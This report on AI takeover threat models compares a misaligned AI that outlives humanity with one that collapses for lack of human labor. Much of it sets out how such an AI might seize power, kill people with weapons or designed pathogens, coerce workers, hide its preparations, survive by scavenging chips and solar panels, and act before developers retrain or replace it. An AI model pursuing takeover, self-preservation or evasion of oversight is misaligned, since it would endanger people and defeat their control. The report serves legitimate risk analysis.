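# When a misaligned AI destroys humanity and then collapses: how bad is it, compared with an AI that survives?

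## How an AI could destroy humanity and then fail itself

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize power and leave humanity unable to direct its own future. Most people who study the risk imagine an AI that defeats humanity, survives without it, and builds its own civilization. This report calls that outcome a *persisting AI successor*. But an AI might instead kill or cripple humanity while still relying on people to run its power plants and make its chips, and then stop working when the power and chips ran out, an outcome called *mutual collapse* here. The people alive at the time lose in both cases, but the worlds left behind are very different. Which is worse is a question about value, but it rests on the engineering question of how an AI able to destroy humanity could fail to outlive it.

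A *misaligned* AI has aims that differ from what its builders, or the people who live with it, want. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that badly specified objectives, harmful human use and unsafe incentives inside institutions can all lead an AI to behave dangerously without malice.

*Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of it. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to feed and house themselves and make decent lives. In disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilization, which could happen even if they are well fed and comfortable. Bales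 uses *takeover* only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. A world that grew too complex for humans to steer would disempower them without a takeover.

*Human extinction* is the death of every human, whatever else survives. A catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if anyone lives, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence that AI could wreck the world's institutions is not yet evidence that it could kill everybody. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had, with or without extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Bales, defines it in terms of the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life". An AI built on Earth might well count as such life, so whether human extinction is an existential catastrophe may depend on what happens to the AI. If the AI stops too, nobody remains to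 realize the potential, unless some new intelligent species appears. If the AI persists, the answer depends on what its civilization is worth. Sienicki and Sienicki class extinction as existential on the assumption that it ends humanity's prospects, and they concede that anyone who thinks a successor could carry those prospects forward would have to revise the classification.

### Why the AI usually survives in the story

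The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover is also a reason to expect the AI to survive it. As Bales sets out the argument, some AI systems will be goal-driven, meaning that they select actions because those actions promote a goal. Power, in the sense of money, technology or control over energy, helps with almost any goal, so many goal-driven systems will seek it. The same reasoning applies to staying in operation, since a system that has stopped running can't promote its goal. An AI that plans a takeover for these reasons will presumably also plan to keep running afterwards.

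Much of the literature assumes that the AI would survive. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes the threat as AI systems disempowering humans entirely and bringing about a future that has "little to do with anything humans value", which presupposes that the AI systems keep running. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, goes further and says that if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, ran a power plant, human helpers would only slow the work down.

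*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes scenarios in which the machine economy becomes self-sufficient before most people die, which makes it easy for the AI to survive. In one, nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots become the world's main producers and consumers, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve within a few years. In another, private companies' robot fleets mine and manufacture enough by 2029 to keep building more robots, and a war between companies and governments later kills most of humanity. But this order of events is an assumption. An AI could become able to do enormous damage before it can run mines, a power grid and a chip industry without help.

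### The case that killing everyone would be suicide

The research group AI Impacts considered the case in which an AI has only the first ability, in an essay also posted on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI, a system powerful enough to remake society). The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts grants that humans could lose like this but denies that the AI would thereby win, because an AI that killed everyone in anything like present society would destroy the system that sustained it.

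The argument is that data centers depend on people to keep running. People run the power plants that supply their electricity and work in the factories that replace the countless parts that break. GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, last about 5 to 7 years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with steps scattered across the world and only a few key firms at each. Much of the knowledge required is unwritten. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it difficult to copy.

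The journalist Timothy B. Lee illustrates the last point in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. An AI that had killed everyone would have to restart them without human help.

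AI Impacts argues that an AI might work out the necessary skills for itself, but could not be confident of success without trying, so killing everyone first would stake its whole future on skills it had never used. Good robot hands would greatly reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still cannot repair a turbine. One reader on LessWrong found this very hard to believe, arguing that an AI that knows a skill once existed, and can see and handle things as well as a person, should be able to recover it. Cotra largely agrees with the reader. She expects AI systems either to have trained on such skills already, because chip makers would pay for that, or to learn well enough from textbooks, bad first attempts and experiment that an unfamiliar task "doesn't spell doom". Neither reply shows that the AI would learn quickly enough once the power had started to fail.

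A careful AI would therefore practice beforehand. AI Impacts argues that people would notice, because it is much easier to tell whether a very capable AI is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid than whether it is lying about its aims. This is probably the weakest of the essay's replies, because it assumes that the practice must be secret. Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, expects AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. If she is right, an AI will not have to hide its practice, because companies will already be using it to do this work.

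The AI might instead coerce or persuade the people who have the skills, and keep them at work until it can replace them. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a few chosen people, because the AI would need all the relevant people, who are spread over the whole world. How much harder depends on how many people are needed, which nobody has measured. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the existing population of AI systems running. Once the figure falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee doubts that it will fall so far soon, because if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the one percent of the job that the robot cannot. An AI that took this route would disempower humanity without mutual collapse, since it would keep a large part of humanity alive,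 perhaps for generations, as one LessWrong reader expected a greedy AI to do.

The remaining objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts agrees that an AI without long-term goals would have no reason to protect its future, but adds that it would also have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts doesn't rule out that such an AI could destroy humanity anyway, since some people kill others and then themselves.

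The sharpest response came from a reader who agreed that a power-seeking AI needs Earth to stay hospitable to humans for more than zero days, but complained that the essay didn't help estimate how many. The reader thought AI Impacts missed obvious partial workarounds because it never tried to think about the problem as the AI would, with every reason to be inventive.

One proposal in the wider debate begins with everyone dead and a single AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge another chip and another panel to run a second AI, then build a third robot from spare parts, and so on. Solar panels work for thirty years. Chips that the robots keep cool and free of dust might last decades, well beyond the 5 to 7 years that AI Impacts assumes, and the world's houses and data centers hold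 hundreds of millions of chips. The AIs could make new chips later, by simpler means than today's supply chain, which is so intricate because it has to make chips cheaply. An AI with no competitors could use electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons. The machines are extremely slow, but they are far easier to build than those that print the best chips today, and an AI that could afford to wait could fill warehouses with them.

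The skeptic argues that the AI would not have time to rebuild. Without operators the grid collapses within days, the AI loses power within two weeks, and the warehouses never get built. But the solar panel in the story was never on the grid. (Many household panels do switch off when the grid goes down, though a good engineer with some wire and car batteries could get around that.) The skeptic accepts that an AI running off the grid could rebuild, slowly and with difficulty. The remaining disagreement is about how much computing the first dangerous AIs will need. Scavenging looks feasible if one chip is enough, but a few rooftop panels could not power a large data center, so an AI that needed one would still lose power within two weeks.

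So AI Impacts is right that killing everyone early would be a terrible risk for an AI, but it goes too far in calling it suicide without qualification.

### How a collapse could come about anyway

An AI with long-term goals and an accurate view of its own needs would wait to destroy humanity until it could survive without humans. For both to collapse, something must therefore go wrong on the AI's side as well.

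The AI may misjudge how much it depends on people. Another reader of the AI Impacts essay called this a "nuclear meltdown", in contrast to a nuclear war. In this scenario, a system strong enough to seize much of the world's computing and communications does so without thinking through the consequences. Later it needs maintenance, but nobody is there to call and the phones do not work. The reader was looking for the greatest harm that the weakest system could do, and suspected that AIs "capable enough to cause harm" but too weak to protect their own interests might appear sooner than the highly capable AIs of the standard story.

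One reader objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would be competent enough to have already secured its independence, and would be unlikely to overlook something so obvious. The objection is fairly strong in that extreme case, though the same reader added that AIs have so far failed in very inhuman ways while being superhuman at narrow tasks. It is much weaker for an AI that cripples civilization without killing everyone, because that takes less competence. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to identify what an AI would need to cause extinction. They found four things: the objective of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human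 support. It would need the last because some people would survive the initial collapse of society, and the AI would have to act again to kill them. An AI that still needed people would probably stop working before then. If Vermeer's team is right, mutual collapse is more likely to leave human survivors than to cause extinction, which matters a good deal to how bad it is.

Acting now can also be a reasonable gamble for an AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it next month. It has little to lose, even if it thinks it is unlikely to survive alone. The AI Impacts argument shows that the gamble is bad for an AI with a secure future, which a misaligned AI may not have.

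Some AI systems also lack long-term goals. A model doing a short task, or a tool used by people who want to do harm, has no distant future to protect, so the suicide argument gives it no reason to hold back. Bales says people take seriously the claim that advanced AI will be goal-driven, though it is far from proven. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. That is reassuring about deliberate takeover but less so about collapse, since a system indifferent to gaining power may also be indifferent to whether its electricity stays on.

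Finally, there may be no single AI to make the decision. Critch and Tsimerman describe states that program automated defense systems to respond at once when a rival crosses a red line. The responses trigger one another, leaders cannot easily reverse them, and the escalation ends in a war that kills almost everyone. None of the systems takes its own survival into account or has the job of keeping the power plants running afterwards. Whether AI systems would cooperate to prevent this is an open question. Bales thinks it depends on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether they have better ways of making agreements with one another than with humans, and whether humans have anything to offer an AI as allies. Sienicki and Sienicki add that institutions which rely on the same models and infrastructure may fail together as a local error spreads. In such an accident, the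 AI systems collapse for the same reason as everything else.

### When AI would stop needing people

All these routes depend on AI still needing human labor. That need ends with what Cotra calls *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could maintain and expand themselves if every human dropped dead. She chose this milestone partly because it bears directly on extinction. AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would, in her words, "be taking themselves down with us".

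Cotra's standard requires the machines to repair and replace everything that wears out, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then into chips, build buildings and power stations, and find new materials as old sources run out. At the start of 2026 she wrote that AIs clearly could not do this, but that they might be able to within five years and more likely than not would be able to within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

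Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how soon robots could replace human workers. Cotra suspects that robots are not yet useful because their software is poor, and software can improve quickly. She also thinks very capable AI might invent small, self-copying machines modeled on biology and skip most of the robots. Lee has spent years reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots. The delivery robots worked well six years ago and are still not everywhere. He thinks replacing people would take 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots. He expects that getting there from a good humanoid prototype would take another 10 to 20 years, and he does not think the prototype is close. Human hands are hard to match. Human bodies also last for decades and heal when cut, while a robot that needed factory repairs every week could not replace a worker.

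Production figures partly support each of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output was doubling every six months from a tiny base. As of April 2026, most of these robots could do little useful work, and buyers wanted them mainly for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become good enough to set off a rush of demand at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Current output of precision reducers, the gearing that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb, would limit production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. On these assumptions, they consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

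At such rates, there wouldn't be 100 million robots, the number Lee gives, until well after 2030. Matching Cotra's tens of millions of people would take less time. If one robot could do the work of one person, factories making 10 million robots a year could reach that number a few years into the 2030s. Her ten-year timeline is therefore possible as far as manufacturing goes, provided the robots become useful soon. Denain and Rivière don't account for robots that help build robots, which would speed up production, and their estimates don't address Lee's worry about repairs.

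The change may also be hard to see when it comes. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines *adequacy* as the point at which machines could keep a sector of the economy going without people, however badly. No major sector has ever reached it. In farming, for example, the tractors would sit idle without people. She says it will be hard to know when AI research first reaches adequacy, because nobody would hand the work over to machines that could barely do it. The same must hold for power plants and chip factories. An AI would have no better way to test this than its owners, so it could conclude that it no longer needed people a few years before that was true.

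Mutual collapse is therefore possible from the time some AI, or some collection of AIs, can cripple humanity until AI becomes self-sufficient. A self-sufficient AI could still perish in other ways, such as a war with another AI, but losing human workers would no longer stop it, so a takeover that killed everyone would leave a persisting AI successor. By Cotra's forecast, this period will more likely than not be over by 2036, while Lee's median puts its end in the 2070s.

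## What would be left when both are gone

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) confirms with a mathematical model that an AI endangers itself by eliminating humans if it relies on them to restore it after a shock. If it eliminates them anyway and then collapses, nobody remains in charge. The world left behind could have 80 million farmers or no living thing larger than a microbe. The worlds a surviving AI could build differ just as much.

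### Six end states

Mutual collapse can take three forms. The mildest leaves a *remnant*, people who have lost a working industrial civilization but can still feed themselves and raise children. In a worse form, no people survive, but forests, fish, birds and mammals do. In the worst, complex life dies too, and only microbes or other very simple organisms remain.

An AI successor that survives can also take three forms. Its members may be conscious and faring well. They may be unconscious, so that a civilization spreads from star to star but no one in it experiences anything. Or the civilization may contain a great deal of suffering, either because the AIs themselves suffer or because they create or keep other beings that do. A real successor could be a mixture, such as a largely unconscious civilization with some suffering minds in it.

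| End state | What is gone for good | What could return |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, human remnant | Billions of lives, and many languages and cultures | Industry, science and a large population, and with them most of what humanity might have achieved |
| Collapse, no humans, complex life survives | Humanity | Wild forests and animal populations, perhaps another intelligent species |
| Collapse, complex life gone | Humanity, and most of what evolution has produced since the first animals | Complex life, if simple organisms survive and have enough time |
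| Successor conscious and faring well | Human control of the future, and possibly humanity | Little that is human unless the AI allows it, though good lives of another kind go on |
| Successor unconscious | The same, and probably the chance of conscious life wherever the AI expands | Very little while the AI holds the resources |
| Successor with much suffering | The same as for any successor | Relief, if the AI changes course or dies out |

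A collapsed AI leaves land, energy and raw materials free for whatever comes next, whereas a surviving one keeps using them, leaving no room for whatever it displaces to come back.

The remnant is the hardest of the six to judge because it may not be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a disaster is not existential if people survive, keep or regain meaningful control over their lives, and retain enough capacity to rebuild, even if the new civilization has different institutions and technologies from today's. They also describe *irreversible civilizational collapse*, in which people live on but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild. If a few thousand people survived the AI, farmed for a million years and then died out, nearly everything humanity might have become would still be lost. A remnant therefore has to recover as well as survive, and there is much better evidence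 that it would survive than that it would recover.

### Whether anyone would survive

Killing everyone is hard. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer describes how his team at RAND considered an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. People are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put up less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The team worried more about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone.

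The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. For example, the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after a bombing killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people. Once an AI is in control, the Observatory argues, it can bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". This is a good objection if the AI survives, but a collapsing AI would run out of time, so RAND's analysis fits mutual collapse better than it fits the takeover that most people worry about.

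Even a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 78 million people, more than lived in the Roman Empire. They would know about crop rotation and germs, and would inherit the stores of a much larger civilization.

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* examines what would happen to such people over the following decades. In her mildest case, half of humanity dies and the infrastructure is undamaged. She doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, but if it did, several billion people would live at first on supplies already in shops and warehouses. After a period of hoarding and violence, a smaller number could live on those supplies for one to ten years, during which they could learn to farm. She expects several tens of millions to survive indefinitely and considers extinction "exceedingly unlikely".

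She then considers worse cases. If 90% of people die and the survivors face wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter, she still thinks extinction is very unlikely, with anywhere from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions surviving. If 99.99% die, some 800,000 people remain, and later shocks probably reduce them to tens of thousands. She calls extinction "fairly unlikely" in this case, but is less sure. She thinks it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors.

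Part of her argument is a calculation that assumes the survivors live in *n* separate groups, each with the same independent chance *p* of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is then *pⁿ*. With 8 million survivors and a very pessimistic *p* of 99%, groups of 10,000 would mean 800 groups and only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction. The chance rises to 45% with groups of 100,000 and 92% with groups of a million, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups so large would almost always die out. The same formula suggests why the danger grows so quickly when fewer people survive. At the same *p*, 80,000 people in bands of 1,000 would have a 45% chance of extinction, and 8,000 people in bands of that size would have a 92% chance.

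Rodriguez acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that each group's risks are independent. Droughts and local wars strike some groups and miss others, but an AI that hunted people, or released the same diseases everywhere, would threaten all the groups at once. If the AI then stopped, most of the remaining dangers would be local again, but the diseases might keep spreading. Rodriguez worries that survivors who feared infection would avoid one another and stay below the minimum viable population, which she puts at 100 to 1,000 people. Even then, extinction would not be certain, since the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

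Most city dwellers could not live off the land. Even the men of the Franklin expedition, who were fit and well supplied, died in the Arctic because they lacked skills that the local Inuit had. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers. Rodriguez expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and materials they need, which would very likely leave more than 50 million people who already know how to live without modern infrastructure.

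### Whether the survivors would recover

Estimates of recovery rest on much thinner evidence. Farming began independently in several places once the climate had settled after the last ice age, so people who lost it would probably take it up again quickly. The industrial revolution happened only once, so it is weak evidence of how likely industry was to develop. One rough estimate is that industry would usually take between 500 and 30,000 years to follow farming if history had an even chance of producing it by the time it did, and between 4,400 and 280,000 years if the chance was one in ten.

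Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked. They could melt down scrap metal, copy surviving machines and read about how they worked. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and some 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. The estimate assumes these advantages would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. The wait would then be 100 to 3,700 years on the hopeful assumption and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the gloomy one. The genus *Homo* has lasted long enough to suggest a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the survivors would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering before a natural cause wiped them out.

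Those odds are too optimistic. Much of the speed-up comes from a guess that surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for science, would make recovery 5 to 10 times faster. Without that guess, the other advantages multiply to between about half and nine times the original speed. The odds also depend on the extinction rate, and the shorter record of *Homo sapiens* shows only that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If it were that high, survivors who needed 33,000 years to recover would more likely than not die out first. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the survivors live on but never industrialize.

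People who have argued about this disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. One optimist allows a century to reach something like ancient Athens and a second century to reach industry, because invention took up most of the time before and the survivors would already know what was possible. Pessimists reply that the first industrial societies burned the fossil fuels that were easy to reach. Charcoal, wind and water could replace some of them, but if energy were expensive, output might never grow faster than the population, and everyone would stay poor. The researcher who made the rough estimate later came to think stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. The optimists are probably right about knowledge, at least for ploughs, vaccines and steam engines. Their argument is weaker for computer chips, since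 survivors would have to restart that industry from textbooks, just as an AI without people would.

If what counts is the long-term future, rebuilding industry is also not enough. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* models the future as a series of stages. A civilization goes from preindustrial to industrial and then enters a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but does not yet have self-sustaining settlements on other planets. If it gets through, it becomes multiplanetary and then interstellar. In the model, it is safe only once it is interstellar. From each stage, it may advance, fall back or go extinct, with probabilities supplied by the model's user.

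The model assigns a fixed, enormous value *V* to an interstellar future and treats everything else as negligible. The expected value of a stage is then *V* times the chance of becoming interstellar from there. The following results use the author's own early inputs, which come with a warning not to take them too seriously.

| Starting point | Chance of becoming interstellar | Loss compared with extinction today |
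|---|---|---|
| Today's time of perils | 0.52 | 0 |
| Preindustrial | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Industrial | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| A future time of perils | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The last column is the fall in the chance divided by today's chance. For the preindustrial state, this is (0.52 − 0.23) / 0.52, or about 0.56, so a collapse to preindustrial life would be a little over half as bad as extinction.

On these inputs, a preindustrial society would have a 23% chance of reaching the stars. It would first have to get through a new time of perils, and its descendants would have only a 28% chance of doing so, against 52% for people today. The chance of rebuilding far enough to enter that period must therefore be 0.23 divided by 0.28, or about 82%, so most of the loss comes after rebuilding. Other users of the model have entered very different probabilities. One participant in the wider debate, who considered fuel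 shortages, endemic disease and worse values among the survivors, put the loss from such catastrophes nearer to 10% of humanity's long-term potential.

Whether a catastrophe that leaves a remnant counts as existential may thus remain undecided for thousands of years after the AI has stopped. *Two tools* criticizes treating existential catastrophe as an either-or category for this reason. A catastrophe that halves humanity's prospects does not permanently destroy them, but it is still very bad.

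### Recovering from an AI

Most research on recovery considers nuclear wars, asteroids and pandemics. The situation after an AI collapses would be somewhat different. Survivors could rebuild without the AI attacking them, which is an important advantage over a world where it survives. According to *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, on AISafety.info, some forecasters think a surviving AI might not bother to attack remote populations as long as they did not start to rebuild civilization, in which case they would be safe only while they stayed poor.

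The infrastructure they inherited could be dangerous, though. Rodriguez expects that fallout and reactor meltdowns would raise the death toll but would not threaten the species. Leftover weapons are harder to assess. A group that got into an abandoned missile base could have at least the destructive power of 1945 without having rebuilt the industry of that time. It is unclear whether anyone could fire the missiles without the codes.

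The AI may be only dormant. If it stopped for lack of electricity, it would still exist on its storage drives, and someone who restored power to a data center could start it again. They might do so deliberately, since it could be the best engineer and doctor left. This danger is greatest if recovery is quick, because drives and chips decay over decades, and a society that took a thousand years to rebuild would find nothing to restart. An AI restarted in a ruined world would depend on people even more than before, which would give it a strong reason to cooperate until it could do without them.

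A slow recovery brings the danger back in another way, because the survivors' descendants would eventually be able to build AI. They might be more careful if they remembered what had happened. But every group would have to stay careful for centuries while its neighbors gained from new technology, and it is hard to think of any useful technology that everyone has given up for that long.

The timing of the collapse could also matter. As AI gets closer to not needing people, machines will do more of the world's skilled work, and fewer people will remember how to do it. If AI collapsed just before it became self-sufficient, the survivors might know less about running a power grid than people do today. This would matter less to subsistence farmers than to anyone trying to restore industry.

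People could prepare for some of this. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilizations that repeatedly collapse and recover. The outcome depends on how much survives each collapse and how long rebuilding takes, and deliberate effort can improve both. The paper recommends "recovery kits" of essential knowledge and points to the Svalbard seed vault in Norway, which holds more than a million samples. After an AI catastrophe, kits printed on paper would have an advantage over anything that needed a computer.

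### How many would die if the AI survived

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power and kept it, about half of the people alive would die and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. He gives these estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as speculative and low-effort.

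About 15 percentage points of that extinction risk come from industrial expansion. AIs that kept building more factories might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for materials, killing people as a side effect. About 5 points come from the takeover itself, because killing people may make the AIs more likely to win, and 4 come from AIs that want to kill people or do something equally bad to them.

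Greenblatt would put the risk higher if sparing people took more time and resources. It would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a slight motive to spare people, either because they cared a little or because others, such as aliens they met, would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing one another.

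One reader objected that a billionth of those resources could still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than giving apples 1% of the pantry. Greenblatt answered that by a slight motive he means a willingness to give up a little in actual decisions, and that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This shows that minds can care in that way, but not that training will produce AIs that do, so 85% looks too confident.

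An AI that collapses early never reaches the industrial expansion, which is the largest source of extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate. The risk from the takeover itself is probably higher than his 5%, because he expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, and an AI that still needs human labor is probably weaker. The death toll could also be much higher than his 50%, because a surviving AI might keep supplying food and power to the people it spared. If nobody did, even Rodriguez's mildest case would leave several tens of millions alive, less than 1% of the present population.

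Mutual collapse is therefore likely to kill more people than a lasting takeover, but less likely to kill everyone. The survivors would be desperately poor but could still decide what to build, whereas people spared by a lasting AI might live comfortably without ever making another important decision.

### What would happen to the rest of nature

Forests might grow back over the cities after a nuclear war, but a surviving AI would compete with them for sunlight and materials. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* describes a superintelligence that covers the Earth's surface with data centers and power plants and scorches it with their waste heat, or cools the planet to near absolute zero because computing is more efficient in the cold. In one scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, AIs build a robot economy that doesn't need people, then harvest the biosphere, including humans, as building material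 and fuel for a new generation of carbon-based AI systems.

Skeptics doubt that an AI could use much of the planet. Most of the Earth is iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, and an industry that also needs rarer elements would run out of them long before it took the planet apart. Even after billions of years of evolution, living things use only a tiny fraction of the Earth's carbon. It is reasonable to doubt, then, that an AI would dismantle the whole planet, but this doesn't make forests much safer, because they grow on the same thin surface that the factories would cover and heat.

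Concern for humans would not necessarily protect nature either. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, but that is still more than keeping people alive would take. An AI that cared very slightly about people might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. Nature would do better under an AI that killed people only in self-defense and did not seek to expand, because plants and animals couldn't shut it down.

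An AI that collapsed before it could run its own industry would not have had time for any of this, so the damage would be limited to what its weapons had done. Complex life survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, although nearly all land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms died out. According to Vermeer, the world's nuclear weapons would put up less ash than the asteroid did. A disease designed to kill humans would spare most other species. To destroy complex life, the AI would probably have to leave behind something that kept going without it, such as self-copying machines, and an AI that could build those could perhaps have kept itself running too.

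After most mutual collapses, the rest of nature would recover and might spread. Human activity now directly influences nearly 90% of plant growth on land, and much of that land would go wild. Whether this would be good depends partly on how wild animals fare. A mutual collapse would also leave time for another intelligent species to evolve, which an expanding AI would probably prevent.

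## Views that count only what happens to humans

On several philosophical views, how bad the catastrophe is depends only on what humans suffer and lose. Someone who dies in a takeover loses the same life whether the AI runs for another week or another billion years. These views also give no weight to the fact that forests could grow back if the AI collapsed too, but might have no room to if it survived.

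*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. The distinction is much like the one between dying and being dead. Some people dread a painful death but don't mind the thought of no longer existing, while others dread both. Almost everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short, but they disagree about whether Being Extinct would make it worse.

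The total badness of extinction is *D* + *L*, where *D* is how bad the process of extinction is and *L* is the further badness of a world without people. On an *equivalence view*, *L* is zero, and extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and deaths it involves. On a *further-loss view*, *L* is positive and may be far larger than *D*. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than one with them, so on their view *L* is negative. If the same people die in the same way, *D* is the same whether or not the AI survives. *L* is also the same, unless a surviving AI preserves something whose loss would count toward *L*.

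### Counting only suffering and deaths

If an AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, the last people would die about 120 years later, and on an equivalence view nothing bad would have happened. On the same view, if the AI instead killed everyone with a pathogen, that would be the worst possible catastrophe, but only because no other catastrophe could have as many victims.

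The utilitarian philosopher Jan Narveson holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who are never born do not miss anything, so he thinks it would not be bad if everyone chose not to have children, and that we have no duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to existing people, and traumatize them. Under contractualism, only the last two count, because only they affect the interests of actual people.

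On this view, whether the AI survives does not affect how wrong the extinction is. A surviving AI might preserve some form of rational life and civilization, but Finneron-Burns does not count the loss of either as a reason why extinction is wrong. Her theory is about the wrongness of acts rather than the badness of outcomes, so strictly it implies that whoever let the AI loose acted equally wrongly in both cases.

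Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that merely possible people cannot have a claim to be brought into existence. They think contractualism itself does not rule out such claims. If they are right, even a contractualist could count the missing generations as a loss. But it is hard to say who has been wronged when nobody meets the claim. It would also be hard to reserve such claims for humans, since a conscious AI with a good life was once a merely possible being too.

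### What else would be lost

Equivalence views make it hard to explain why extinction seems so much worse than a very large number of ordinary deaths. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. Anyone who holds a further-loss view has to explain why that matters, and the explanation determines whether an AI could take the place of those survivors.

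The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the 99% catastrophe would kill about 8.1 billion, and killing everyone would add 82 million. On an equivalence view, the step from peace to 99% is 99 times as bad as the step from 99% to 100%. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that there could be 500 trillion such people, about 60,000 times the number alive today, assuming a steady population, 100-year lives, and that humanity lasts another 10 million years.

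Parfit's comparison doesn't include a world in which an AI civilization outlives humanity. Someone who counts only human lives would consider that outcome as bad as any other in which all humans die. But Parfit also described people who care less about the sum of happiness than about achievements in science, the arts and moral progress. The greatest of these achievements may lie centuries ahead, and an AI might be responsible for some of them.

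The idea that extinction would leave important business unfinished goes back to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops it as an alternative to the view that what would be lost is welfare. According to *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, a reply to the article, Knutzen argues that further cultural developments would make human history more "collectively meaningful". The reply contends that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful individual life, the reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those he gives.

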